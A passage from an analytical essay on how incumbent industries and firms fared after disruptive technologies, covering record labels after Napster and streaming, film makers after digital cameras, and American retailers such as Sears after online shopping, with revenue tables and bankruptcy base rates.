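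In those years, listeners were shifting from buying albums to buying single songs. IFPI's *Recording Industry in Numbers* (2015) puts revenue in 2010 at $2.2 billion from single-track downloads and $1.0 billion from downloads of whole albums. A listener who could buy one song for 99 cents had less reason to buy the whole album. This cause is difficult to separate from piracy, since record companies might have resisted selling single songs for longer if listeners had not already been taking them for free.

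Listeners kept most of the money the record industry lost, whichever cause mattered more. Napster charged them nothing, and people who bought one song instead of an album kept the difference, much as advertisers did when they moved to Craigslist.

### Copyright and the record shops

Record companies and record shops faced the same technology, but the companies owned the copyright in their recordings, including back catalogues built up over decades. Apple and Spotify could replace the shops without their consent, but needed a licence from the copyright owners to offer the songs legally. Each large company controlled so many popular recordings that most listeners would have found a service without them incomplete. Copyright was a complementary asset, which is something an incumbent owns that stays valuable under the new technology.

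Rechardt (2025) argues in *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* that record companies could not negotiate fair terms without these exclusive rights. Rechardt is IFPI's chief legal officer, so he has an interest in the argument, but the revenue figures give it some support. In 2014, 41 million subscribers brought record companies $1.57 billion, according to IFPI. Free, ad-supported services brought in only $641 million, although YouTube alone had more than a billion users.

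IFPI blamed this gap on laws that shielded websites from liability for their users' uploads and so left music owners with little power to refuse. Part of the gap would have existed anyway, because a subscriber pays more than an advertiser will pay to reach one listener. Most large platforms have since taken licences, and ad-supported streaming earned record companies about $5.4 billion in 2025.

Record companies held the same copyrights throughout the collapse, however. The copyrights were of little use against millions of people copying songs at home, because suing them one by one would have cost too much. They became valuable again once listeners moved to a few services that could pay and had something to lose in court. Copyright kept the companies in business until then and gave them a large share of the recovery, but it did not prevent 15 years of falling revenue.

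Record shops had leases, trained staff and shelves of CDs, none of which a streaming service needs. Tower Records, one of the best-known American chains, went bankrupt for a second time in 2006 and closed its stores. HMV, the largest British chain, became insolvent in 2013 and again in 2018. It still trades under a new owner, so it counts as a survivor that went through restructuring.

IFPI's series measures only what record companies receive, so it leaves out the shops' losses. If shoppers did pay $40 billion in 1999 and record companies received $26.6 billion, about a third of the money went to shops, wholesalers and sales taxes. Record companies' physical sales have since fallen 88% in real terms, and the remaining $5.3 billion includes CDs from online sellers such as Amazon.

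Newspapers had no comparable control over classified advertising. An ad for a used car belongs to the seller, who can post it anywhere, so Craigslist didn't need a licence from a newspaper.

### From five majors to three

Five companies, known as the majors, dominated recorded music in 1999: Universal, Sony, Warner, EMI and BMG. Sony and Bertelsmann, which owned BMG, merged their record companies in 2004, and Sony bought Bertelsmann's share in 2008. The investment firm Terra Firma bought EMI in 2007, largely with a loan from Citigroup, and lost it to the bank in 2011. Universal bought EMI's recorded music business in 2012. European regulators made Universal sell some of EMI's labels, and Warner bought the largest of these, Parlophone, in 2013.

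All five majors therefore survived by the definition used here, two of them only through a successor. All five also restructured, Warner through large layoffs in 2004 and the other four through mergers. A table listing only the three present-day companies would also show 100% survival but would omit the two lost competitors.

Employees fared worse than the survival of the companies' names would suggest. In January 2008, EMI announced that it would cut between 1,500 and 2,000 of its 5,500 jobs, or roughly a third. This was one company's plan, so it doesn't show how many jobs the industry lost overall.

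Investors' results depended on when they bought. Terra Firma lost its whole investment in EMI during the decline. Universal bought most of the same recordings in 2012, three years before revenue began to grow again.

The rise in industry revenue since 2014 does not exactly measure the incumbents' recovery, because not all of it went to the major labels. IFPI's totals include an estimate for independent companies and for artists who release their own music. Rechardt puts new uploads to streaming services at more than 100,000 a day, a growing number of them AI-generated.

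### The same case in 2010 and in 2025

A forecaster adding music to a reference class would have recorded a collapse in 2010 but could record a success in 2025, even with the same starting year.

| Outcome since 1999 | Scored in 2010 | Scored in 2014 | Scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, without adjusting for inflation | −38% | −41% | +42% |
| Revenue, after inflation | −53% | −59% | −26% |
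| Largest real loss so far | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| Majors that survive, including through a successor | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Separate majors | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first row changes sign. The second keeps its sign but crosses the 50% mark, which matters if a forecaster is counting industries that have lost more than half their real revenue. In a class of five where two of the other four have, the base rate is 60% if music is scored in 2010 and 40% if it is scored in 2025. In a class this small, the date used for one case can change the estimate by 20 percentage points.

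The third row, which uses the definition of revenue loss from the first section, cannot improve after the low point. This makes it more stable, but it does not distinguish an industry that recovers from one that never does. Lenders may care most about the depth of the fall, because a company has to pay its debts while its revenue is falling. Someone deciding whether to hold a music catalogue for 30 years also needs the later figures.

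Fixing the time span in advance prevents a forecaster from choosing a convenient end date, but the choice of span still affects the result. Real revenue was down 49% ten years after Napster, 59% after 15 years and 29% after 25 years. A 15-year window, which sounds reasonable for a study of new technology, happens to end in the worst year on record.

The industry's own leaders misjudged when it would recover. IFPI's chairman, John Kennedy, wrote in the introduction to IFPI (2009) that record companies were reinventing themselves and were better placed than many other sectors to get through the recession. Revenue fell by another 10% over the next five years. In early 2013 his successor, Frances Moore, announced that the industry was on the path to recovery, but revenue fell in both 2013 and 2014. The industry did eventually recover, but too late to help a company with loans due in 2011.

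A careful forecaster would have found only faint signs of the recovery in 2010, but clearer ones by 2014. In 2010, IFPI counted eight million paying subscribers, and subscriptions brought in $319 million, about 2% of revenue. By 2014, subscription revenue was growing by 39% a year and ad-supported streaming revenue by almost as much, while physical sales and downloads were each shrinking by about 8%. If those rates had continued for one more year, streaming would have added about $860 million, slightly more than the roughly $840 million lost from older formats. Total revenue did start to grow in 2015.

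National figures also gave some warning. In 2014 revenue rose 19.2% in South Korea, where subscriptions already led the market, and fell 5.5% in Japan, where CDs and other physical formats still made up 78% of sales. Sweden had also switched to subscriptions, but its revenue grew only 1.3% that year, so the switch did not guarantee rapid growth.

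## Photographic film after digital cameras

Record companies eventually earned money from the technology that had hurt them, but most photographic film manufacturers did not. By 2010, worldwide demand for film was less than a tenth of what it had been in 2000. Of four large manufacturers, one went bankrupt, one now has record revenue, and two left the film business but continued selling other products.

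### Why film was profitable

George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, sold his first Kodak camera for $25 in 1888 and was selling one for $1 by 1900. He expected to earn at least as much from the film a camera used as from the camera itself, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of the company. The plan worked for a century, and in 2000 film and related products such as printing paper brought in 72% of Kodak's revenue and 66% of its operating profit, according to PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived*. At its Japanese rival Fujifilm, the figures were 60% and 66%.

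Few companies could make colour film, so these profits attracted little competition. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business until 2003, describes the process in *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review). A machine coated a 60-inch-wide sheet of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals, each of a precise thickness, at 300 feet per minute. Workers spliced on new rolls without stopping the line, then cut and packed the film, all in the dark. Some 30 or 40 companies had once made black-and-white film, but most could not master colour. Shih thought only Fujifilm and the Belgian company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously challenge Kodak.

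A digital camera captures the picture on a semiconductor chip, so making one requires no coating line. The chip is made with the same general technology as computer processors and communications chips. Suppliers sold the parts to anyone, so a good engineer could assemble a camera without knowing anything about film. Dozens of electronics companies made cameras this way, and the average price of a digital camera fell from $393 in 2000 to $78 in 2012.

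When digital cameras replaced film, film manufacturers lost their main product and their protection from competitors at the same time. Their skill in coating film didn't help them make camera sensors, though it was useful for some products outside photography. Record companies, by contrast, had copyrights that were still worth money on Spotify.

Much of the lost revenue stayed with the people who took the pictures. They no longer had to buy film or pay to have it developed, and they printed few of their digital photographs. Shops lost income too, because developing and printing had been one of the two or three most profitable activities at many retail chains.

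### How fast demand fell

The lag between the arrival of digital cameras and the peak in film sales depends on which camera counts as the arrival. Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built a portable digital camera in 1975, but Kodak did not put it on sale. Kodak's first digital camera for professional photographers came out in 1991 and cost at least $20,000. Apple's QuickTake 100, which Kodak designed and made, went on sale to ordinary computer users in 1994. Worldwide film sales peaked in 2001, ten years after the professional camera and seven years after the QuickTake.

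The seven-year figure is the better comparison for newspapers (five years) and music (less than one), because Craigslist and Napster were for ordinary users from the start. The lag was shorter in Japan, where Casio began selling a consumer digital camera in 1995 and colour film shipments peaked in 1997, according to *The Structure of Core Business Conversion*, a Japanese case study of Fujifilm.

After 2001 the world market for film shrank slowly at first, then at what Fujifilm calls a "frightening pace" of 20–30% a year. It fell to a tenth of its size in nine years, an average decline of 23% a year. Fujifilm's sales of colour film fell from ¥156 billion in 2005 to ¥33 billion in 2010, an average decline of 27% a year.

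Fujifilm anticipated the decline but underestimated its speed. In 2006, its chief executive, Shigetaka Komori, said that the company had planned for demand to fall by 10% a year but that demand was falling by more than 20% (The Japan Times, *Fuji Photo plans to ax 5,000 jobs, reduce its film lineup*).

An error of that size matters a lot when most costs are fixed. Suppose a factory sells 100 million rolls of film a year at $3 each. Materials cost $1 per roll, and running the factory costs another $50 million a year regardless of output. The table compares two rates of decline over five years.

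| | At the start | After falling 10% a year | After falling 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls sold | 100 million | 59 million | 24 million |
| Revenue | $300 million | $177 million | $71 million |
| Costs | $150 million | $109 million | $74 million |
| Profit | $150 million | $68 million | −$3 million |

With the slower decline, the factory still earns nearly half its original profit and can help pay for a new business. With the faster decline, it earns nothing, even though it still sells almost a quarter of its original volume. The real timing was similar. In *Fujifilm*, an extract from his memoir, Komori recalls that film and related products went from earning two thirds of the company's profit to making a loss in four or five years.

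Closing part of a factory is harder than the example suggests. Kodak's machines could make film only in large batches, and at one point a year's sales of one type of film were less than one batch. Film has a limited shelf life, so Kodak could not stockpile several years' supply. Dropping the unpopular types pushed more photographers towards digital cameras. For some years, sales of cinema film covered much of the factory's overhead, but then cinemas switched to digital projectors.

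### Did Kodak ignore digital photography?

Much of the historical record contradicts the popular story that Kodak invented the digital camera, shelved it to protect film and noticed its mistake too late.

Kodak set up a team of 22 researchers in 1972 to develop electronic sensors. By 1978 it was forecasting internally that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, an earlier draft of their study. The forecast proved accurate. Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels in 1986 and later sold dozens of digital camera models. It had the largest share of the American market in 2004 and in 2005, when its share was 21.3%.

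Some evidence suggests that Kodak held back digital cameras to protect film. When Sasson's manager asked whether work on the prototype should continue, the head of the division answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail." Stephen Waybright, an engineer at Kodak until 1997, wrote in a comment on Shih's article that the company promoted digital products only where they would not take sales from film. Shih disagrees, but he had run the division he was defending. Vinokurova and Kapoor also relied partly on insiders, interviewing 23 Kodak executives and technologists who had spent an average of nearly 24 years there. Their archival documents and the market-share figures are less open to the objection of possible bias, and Kodak would not have led the American market in digital cameras if it had ignored them.

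Shih concedes that Kodak's managers failed to see what digital photography would do to printing. They expected people who took digital pictures to keep paying for prints. Kodak installed about 10,000 printing kiosks in shops, and in 2001 it bought Ofoto, a photo-sharing website that it used mainly to sell prints. In 2007 it launched a line of home inkjet printers, hoping to profit from the ink. Apple introduced the iPhone that year, and people increasingly looked at their photographs on a screen.

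Selling digital cameras did not solve the problem either. Kodak was losing $60 on each one by 2001, according to a Harvard case study that PetaPixel cites, and its digital photography business did not break even until 2003. Kodak led the American market but declined elsewhere. PetaPixel reports that Kodak's worldwide share fell from 27% in 1999 to 15% in 2003 and 7% in 2010. In 2011, the year before the bankruptcy, film still earned an operating profit of $34 million, while the digital camera division lost $349 million.

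Camera phones then took much of the market from digital cameras. A film company that had managed the change to digital perfectly would have faced a second change within about ten years.

Copiers and medicines brought in more than two fifths of Kodak's sales in 1991, although the company is also often blamed for failing to diversify, and PetaPixel gives this as the main reason for its collapse. Kodak launched its first plain-paper copier in 1975 and had more than half the market for high-volume machines by 1978. Xerox and IBM fought back, and by 1984 Kodak's share was below 20%. In 1988, Kodak borrowed heavily to buy the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion, mostly to enter the prescription drug business.

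George Fisher, who became Kodak's chief executive in 1993, concluded that only film generated significant cash and that it could not support all the other businesses. Between 1994 and 1996 Kodak sold or spun off its drug, chemical and copier sales businesses to concentrate on photography. Film sales peaked five years later. In 2007 Kodak also sold its profitable medical imaging business for $2.35 billion.

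Kodak diversified, but it gave up most of the new businesses before it needed them. A manager in 1994 could have defended that choice, since film was still very profitable and the copier business was losing money. The choice is easier to call a mistake now that we know when film collapsed.

Kodak's revenue fell by 48% between 2000 and 2010, or about 59% after inflation. American newspapers lost almost the same share of their advertising revenue in those years, after inflation, even though demand for film fell much further than demand for newspapers. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, and its old shareholders lost their entire investment when it emerged in 2013. Its consumer film business went to its British pension plan. Kodak also sold its photo kiosks and let other companies put its name on digital cameras, as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Analysis Kodaks Fuzzy Future* describes.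 It still exists as a much smaller company that mainly serves commercial printers.

Kodak employed more than 145,000 people in the 1980s and about 17,000 when it went bankrupt. Some of the difference is jobs that moved to new owners. Sterling alone had more than 20,000 employees, and Eastman Chemical, which Kodak spun off in the 1990s, is now a large company. But Kodak also laid off many workers. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, records a 2003 plan to eliminate around 30,000 jobs in five years.

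### Fujifilm, Konica and Agfa

Fujifilm started from a similar position, with 70% of the Japanese film market and 35% of the world market, according to the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Changing Japan*. In 2006 it set aside ¥165 billion to shrink its film business and announced 5,000 job cuts, equal to about 7% of the 75,638 employees it had in March 2005, according to ITWeb.

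Komori also had engineers spend a year and a half listing the company's technologies and looking for other markets that could use them. One result was a film for television and computer screens, which relies on the same coating skills as photographic film and now has about 70% of its market. Another was a line of skin creams, because the gelatin in photographic film comes from collagen, which is also found in skin. Fujifilm bought a drug company in 2008. Its digital cameras helped much less, and merely broke even in the period covered by International Business Times' *Fujifilm to shift digital camera output to China*.

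By 2011 film made up about 1% of Fujifilm's sales, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A figure of 60% for 2000 is not comparable because it also includes paper, chemicals and other products. Miller and SkipA, in the photography forum thread *Fuji statement commitment to film*, put film alone at 19% in 2000 but don't name a source. The whole imaging division, which also includes cameras, brought in less than 16% of revenue in 2010.

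PetaPixel reports that Fujifilm's revenue grew by 57% between 2000 and 2010, but much of that growth came from a change in accounting. Fujifilm owned half of Fuji Xerox, a copier company, until 2001, when it bought another quarter and began to count all of Fuji Xerox's sales as its own. Fuji Xerox still made nearly half of Fujifilm's sales in 2018, according to Fortune (2018). If its share in 2010 was 45%, Fujifilm's other businesses made about ¥86 that year for every ¥100 they made in 2000, a decline of about 14%.

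That is still a good result for a company that had just lost most of its main business, but the new products had not yet replaced film. Copiers provided a large part of Fujifilm's sales. Fujifilm had entered that business decades earlier in partnership with Xerox, while Kodak had to compete against Xerox and failed.

Luck also played a part. Komori ordered four production lines for screen film when his managers wanted to start with one. At the time, plasma screens, which do not need the film, might still have won the market. If they had, his decision would now be seen as reckless.

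Fujifilm has since grown well beyond its former size. Its revenue reached a record ¥3,357 billion in the year to March 2026 (Fujifilm, 2026). Healthcare and semiconductor materials were among the main reasons. Instant cameras and their film are also selling well, so a small part of the old film business has recovered.

Konica, another Japanese company, was the third-largest maker of camera film. Its annual revenue fell 8% between 1998 and 2002, from ¥584 billion to ¥540 billion, and it merged with the camera maker Minolta in 2003. In late 2005 the merged company expected ¥90 billion in restructuring costs, according to Layne, in *Japan's Konica Minolta heavy loss*. The company announced in January 2006 that it would give up both cameras and film, and planned to cut 3,700 of its 33,000 jobs. Konica Minolta still operates, mainly making office printers and other business equipment.

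Agfa-Gevaert left consumer film earlier, selling the business in late 2004 to a group led by its managers. The new company, AgfaPhoto, became insolvent about six months later. Agfa-Gevaert carried on with printing and medical products, but its revenue fell from about €5.3 billion in 2000 to €2.9 billion in 2010, partly because of the sale.

### Base rates for the product and for the companies

| Company | What happened to its film business | Total revenue | Job cuts | Company today |
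|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Passed to its British pension plan in 2013 | −48%, 2000–2010 | About 30,000 planned in 2003 | Much smaller, after bankruptcy |
| Fujifilm | Kept, at about 1% of sales | +57%, 2000–2010 (about −14% without Fuji Xerox) | 5,000 in 2006 | Record revenue |
| Konica | Closed after 2006 | −8%, 1998–2002 | 3,700 planned in 2006 | Part of Konica Minolta |
| Agfa-Gevaert | Sold in 2004, insolvent in 2005 | About −44%, 2000–2010 | No comparable figure | Much smaller |

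All four companies restructured and survived, if traceable successors count. Only Kodak went bankrupt as a whole. A forecaster who knew in 2000 that demand for film would fall by more than 90% could not have worked out from this which company would go bankrupt. Many people would have expected it to be Fujifilm or Konica rather than Kodak, which had the most famous brand and the longest record in digital research.

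Comparisons that use film as a warning usually mention only Kodak, the most famous failure, which implies a bankruptcy rate of 100%. Kodak was the only one of the four companies to go bankrupt, so the rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81%. All four companies survived, including Kodak, and the interval for the survival rate is 40% to 100%.

If the forecast is about film businesses rather than their parent companies, Agfa's counts as a second insolvency. This doubles the rate to 50%, with an interval of 7% to 93%.

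Adding more film makers to the reference class requires deciding which ones belong. Polaroid, which made instant film, had 21,000 employees at its peak and went bankrupt in October 2001. Film sales were at their highest that year, so digital cameras were probably only part of the cause. Including Polaroid brings the bankruptcy rate among parent companies to two in five.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the companies as independent cases. They all faced the same technology in the same years and competed for the same customers. Konica's exit, for example, left more of the remaining market to Kodak and Fujifilm.

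A forecast for a company therefore needs two probabilities, one for the collapse of its product and one for bankruptcy if that happens. Suppose a lender thinks that a company's main product has a 30% chance of collapsing, and that the company would not go bankrupt otherwise. If collapse always led to bankruptcy, the chance of bankruptcy would be 30%. At the four film makers' rate of 25%, it would be 30% × 25%, or 7.5%. Using the two ends of the interval for that rate gives a range from 0.2% to 24%.

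## American retail after online shopping

Online shopping has spread through American retail much more slowly than the collapse in world demand for film, which fell by 90% in nine years. Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995, and 31 years later Americans still spend more than four fifths of their retail money offline. Sinofsky used this case to reassure software investors, citing Walmart as an example. The example of Sears, which was larger than Walmart until about 1990, would have supported the opposite forecast.

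### Online sales as a share of retail

The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) begins in the last quarter of 1999, when online sales were 0.6% of retail. The share passed 5% in late 2011 and 10% in 2019. In spring 2020, when the pandemic closed many shops, it jumped from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter, as much as it had risen in the previous four years. The share had fallen to 14.2% by spring 2022 and did not return to 16.3% until spring 2025.

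The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) first estimated that online sales made up 17.1% of retail sales in the second quarter of 2026. The bureau revised its figures on 19 November 2026 and added the third quarter, when online sellers took nearly 18% of retail spending, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Online sales had risen 10.4% in a year, while all retail sales had risen 5.6%.

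These shares are seasonally adjusted. Without the adjustment, the share was 17.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 18.9% in the fourth, which includes Christmas. The revision also raised the unadjusted figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 16.4% to 17.1%, so comparing an old release with a new one can make a revision look like growth.

The online share also depends on what counts as retail. The U.S. Census Bureau includes cars and fuel, which few people buy online, and leaves out travel and ticket agencies (*Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026*, 2026). Both choices make the online share smaller.

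### Amazon and Costco

In *The Ongoing Evolution of US Retail*, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2015) found that two new types of giant store, the warehouse club and the supercentre, had changed retail more than e-commerce had. A warehouse club such as Costco charges a membership fee and sells in bulk, and a supercentre is a supermarket and a discount store under one roof. Their evidence came from company accounts and government data on sales, jobs and store numbers.

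Between 1992 and 2013, sales at warehouse clubs and supercentres grew from $40 billion to $420 billion, while sales at online and mail-order sellers grew from $35 billion to $348 billion. More than a third of online and mail-order sales in 2013 still came from offline orders. Amazon added about $38 billion of US sales between 2000 and 2013, while Costco added $50 billion. This comparison understates Amazon's effect, because Amazon counts only its fees as revenue when another business sells through its site.

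Revenue at traditional department stores, a category that excludes discount stores, peaked in 1999 and had fallen 37% by 2013, or about 55% after inflation. Newspapers lost a similar share of their advertising revenue, even though only 5.8% of retail sales were online in 2013. Traditional department stores lost 350,000 jobs between 2000 and early 2015, while warehouse clubs and supercentres added 660,000.

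To test whether the two trends were connected, Hortaçsu and Syverson compared 3,136 counties between 2003 and 2013. In simplified form, their equation is

change in department stores = a + b × (change in clubs and supercentres) + local growth

The estimate of b was −0.69, so each extra club or supercentre was associated with 0.69 fewer department stores. The average county gained 0.67 clubs or supercentres, which predicts a loss of 0.46 department stores. The actual average loss was 0.40. Controlling for the number of online and mail-order businesses in the county as well reduced the size of b by about a third.

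The close match may be partly an artefact of how stores are classified. Walmart spent those years turning discount stores into supercentres, and the official category of department stores includes discount stores. If the county figures follow that category, each conversion counts as one department store lost and one supercentre gained, although no shop went out of business. A loss of 0.40 department stores per county comes to about 1,250 nationwide, and Walmart alone had about 1,000 fewer discount stores in 2013 than in 2003.

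By the same method, each new warehouse club or supercentre was also associated with 5.5 fewer furniture shops and 6.4 more pharmacies and other health shops. It is hard to believe that a single store caused these changes. Walmart and Costco probably built in places that were also changing for other reasons. The national sales and job figures are better evidence because they separate traditional department stores from discount stores.

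### How the forecast held up

Hortaçsu and Syverson expected most retail to remain physical. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the online share of each of 11 products:

share in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−B × (t − m)))

Here m is the year in which half of the product's sales are online, and B sets how fast sales move online. For clothing, B is 0.15 and m is 2024. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for 2025, using their estimates for six of the products.

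| Product | Total sales in 2013 | Online share in 2013 | Year the curve reaches 50% | Curve's value for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music and videos | $12 billion | 80% | 2009 | 99% |
| Books and magazines | $24 billion | 44% | 2015 | 85% |
| Electronics and appliances | $103 billion | 18% | 2017 | 86% |
| Clothing and shoes | $291 billion | 15% | 2024 | 54% |
| Drugs, health and beauty | $375 billion | 5% | 2037 | 17% |
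| Food and drink | $651 billion | 1% | 2039 | 8% |

The first products to move online were small categories. Weighting the curves for all 11 products by 2013 sales gives a forecast of about 15% of retail online in 2025, assuming the online share of everything else stayed the same. The actual share was 16.4% before the November revision and is about 17% after it. The forecast for the whole sector was good, although errors for individual products may have cancelled out.

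Hortaçsu and Syverson also calculated that the online share of retail sales would stay below 20% even if nine of the 11 products moved online completely. They called this case "rather extreme", but the actual share is now only a few percentage points below 20%.

Online sales have overtaken sales at warehouse clubs and supercentres since 2012, when the four largest club and supercentre companies sold almost 50% more than all online sellers combined. By 2025 online sales had reached about $1.25 trillion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026). Clubs, supercentres and other general stores, excluding department stores, were selling about $890 billion a year last winter, based on monthly figures in the Census Bureau's *Retail Sales* (2026). The two totals may overlap, since Walmart and Costco also sell online.

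### Department stores, bookshops and grocers

| Type of shop | Latest monthly sales | Leading chains |
|---|---|---|
| Department stores, including discount | $10.7 billion (February 2025) | Sears, Kmart and JCPenney went bankrupt; Macy's and Kohl's did not |
| Bookshops | $0.6 billion (February 2026) | Borders closed; Barnes & Noble survived |
| Music and video shops | No comparable figure | Tower Records and Virgin closed their American stores |
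| Grocers | $75.7 billion (February 2026) | Kroger and Albertsons still lead |
| Clubs, supercentres and other general stores | $74.6 billion (February 2026) | Walmart and Costco grew |

Department stores had sales of about $19 billion a month in 2000. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Retail Sales* (2025) reports monthly sales of $10.7 billion, a fall of about 45%, or 70% after inflation. Department store employment has recovered slightly since the pandemic, from 21% below its 2017 level in 2020 to 14% below it in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Retail Trade* (2025).

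Bookshops are a clearer case of harm from online selling, because 44% of book and magazine sales were already online in 2013. Bookshop sales peaked at about $17 billion in 2007, or $1.4 billion a month. From October 2025 to February 2026, they averaged $755 million a month, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. After inflation, that is about two thirds less than in 2007. The true fall is probably larger, since those five months include Christmas and the start of a college term, when bookshops sell more.

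Even so, the two largest bookshop chains had different fates. Borders handed its online sales to Amazon in 2001, took them back in 2008 and went bankrupt in 2011, closing all its remaining stores. Barnes & Noble lost much of its value but stayed in business. An investment firm bought it in 2019, and the chain has since been opening shops again.

Online shopping was little threat to grocers at first, as only 0.9% of food and drink sales were online in 2013. Supercentres were a more immediate threat because they sold the same food, and food shops' share of retail sales fell from 20% in 1992 to 14% in 2013.

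Shoppers kept some of the money that older shops lost. Hortaçsu and Syverson report that retailers' margins on consumer spending fell from 11.9% in 1997 to 10.6% in 2013. At 2013 spending levels, the drop is worth about $150 billion a year, although nobody has separated the part due to online sellers from the part due to Walmart, Costco and better logistics.

### Sears

Sears started as a mail-order company in the 1890s and for decades sold almost everything through its catalogue. It closed the general catalogue in 1993, two years before Amazon opened. Walmart had already overtaken Sears in stores by then, so Sears's decline can't be blamed simply on leaving mail order just before online shopping began.

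Kmart, a discount chain, went bankrupt in 2002 and bought Sears in 2005. The table combines the two companies' revenues for 2000 so that the merger does not look like growth.

| Year | Revenue of Sears and Kmart | In 2017 dollars | Online share of US retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $78 billion | $111 billion | 0.9% |
| 2006 | $53 billion | $64 billion | 2.9% |
| 2013 | $36 billion | $38 billion | 5.8% |
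| 2017 | $17 billion | $17 billion | 8.8% |

The combined revenue of Sears and Kmart fell by 85% after inflation in 17 years. About half of the loss came before 2007, when online sales were around 3% of retail. Some of that early loss came from Sears selling its credit-card business and Kmart closing roughly 600 stores during its bankruptcy.

Online competition was stronger in the goods Sears sold than in retail as a whole, so the national share understates the threat to Sears. In Hortaçsu and Syverson's curves, the online share of clothing, furniture and electronics sales rose from 6–7% in 2006 to 15–18% in 2013. If online sellers took these sales evenly from all physical shops, a typical shop lost 9–12% of its sales. Sales at Sears and Kmart fell 41% after inflation over the same seven years. On this rough estimate, online shopping explains between a fifth and a third of that fall.

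The rest of Sears's decline had several causes. Walmart, Target and Home Depot competed for the same customers, and the housing crash reduced demand for appliances. Sears also spent about $6 billion buying back its own shares in the years after its merger with Kmart, while investing much less in its stores than its rivals did. It later spun off or sold businesses such as the clothing company Lands' End, which reduced its revenue without any loss of customers.

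The estimate could still be too low. Department stores, like film factories, have high fixed costs, so a store that loses a tenth of its sales can lose all its profit and have nothing left for repairs. Online shopping may also have mattered more after 2013, when revenue halved in four years. But a company that invested normally might have survived losing sales to online shopping, as Macy's and Target did.

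Sears filed for bankruptcy in October 2018, and its shareholders lost almost everything. It had about 700 stores, down from about 3,500 at the merger, and 68,000 employees, down from more than 300,000. Its chairman's investment firm bought most of what remained. By 2025 fewer than ten full-size Sears stores were open, but they had a traceable owner, so Sears counts as a survivor under the definition in the first section.

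### Why shops kept most of their sales

Companies can deliver classified ads and songs over the internet at almost no cost, but they need a van to deliver a sofa. Delivery costs matter most for cheap and heavy goods. If a parcel costs $7 to deliver, that is 5% of the price of a $140 pair of boots but half the price of a $14 bag of dog food. Customers who buy the dog food in a shop take it home at their own expense.

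Selling food online adds further costs because someone has to pick dozens of items for each order and keep some of them cold until the customer is at home. Laws protected some other sellers. American franchise rules make it very difficult to sell new cars only online, and cars and parts were 22% of retail sales in 2013.

These costs gave established chains time to respond, and their stores became useful for online sales. About 90% of Americans live within ten miles of a Walmart, so Walmart can use its stores as small warehouses and pickup points. In the year to January 2025, online orders brought in roughly $80 billion, or 17% of its American sales, close to the online share of retail as a whole. Walmart's stores were a complementary asset, much as copyrights were for record companies.

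However, turning the stores into an online business was expensive. Walmart opened its online shop in the 1990s but did not report a quarterly profit from e-commerce until 2025. A chain with heavy debts could not have waited that long. Sears failed even though it had stores across the country, warehouses and a century's experience of home delivery.

The slow change also helped retail workers as a group, whose number grew from 13.3 million in 1990 to 15.6 million in early 2015. Online and mail-order companies sold $1.17 million of goods per employee in 2013, about four times the figure for retail as a whole, so moving $1 million of sales online would cut the jobs needed from 3.4 to 0.9. This calculation excludes delivery drivers and others who work for separate companies.

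### Different base rates within one sector

Total American retail sales have kept growing except during recessions, while department stores lost 70% of their real revenue over the same period. The sector's total therefore doesn't show the collapse of one of its main formats, but a forecaster who looked only at Sears would have missed the growth of Walmart and Costco.

The ten largest American retailers by sales in 1995, the year Amazon opened, give a base rate for companies. Choosing them by their 1995 size avoids selecting on the outcome.

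| Main business in 1995 | Companies | Bankruptcies since |
|---|---|---|
| Department and discount stores | Walmart, Sears, Kmart, JCPenney, Dayton Hudson (now Target) | 3 of 5 |
| Groceries, bulk goods and home improvement | Kroger, American Stores, Safeway, Costco, Home Depot | 0 of 5 |

All ten companies survive, some only through a successor, but three went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. Among department and discount stores, the rate is 60%. Putting Walmart and Target in a separate class of supercentres would raise that rate to 100%, but only hindsight justifies doing so, since in 1995 both still relied mainly on stores without a full grocery section.

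These rates include every bankruptcy after online shopping arrived, whatever the cause. Kmart first went bankrupt when online sales were less than 2% of retail, so Amazon is very unlikely to have been the main reason. Sears lost most of its revenue for other reasons. JCPenney filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, when it had large debts and the pandemic had closed its stores, after years of competition from both websites and discount chains. If online shopping was the main cause only at JCPenney, the rate of bankruptcies due to it is 10%. If it was not the main cause there either, the rate is zero.

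## How often large companies are displaced: evidence from many industries

Three of the ten largest American retailers of 1995 later went bankrupt, but retail is one of the sectors that the internet changed most, so that rate may not apply to companies in general. Estimating a broader rate requires a sample of companies from every industry, chosen before anyone knew what would happen to them. Many writers use the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's yearly ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, and have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

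### Three counts of the Fortune 500

In *How Incumbents Survive and Thrive*, the management professor Julian Birkinshaw (2022) argued that the internet had destroyed far fewer large companies than people think. He counted only 17 companies on the 2020 list of 500 that did not exist in 1995. *The Economist* made a similar count in 2023 and found 52 companies created after 1990, according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger.

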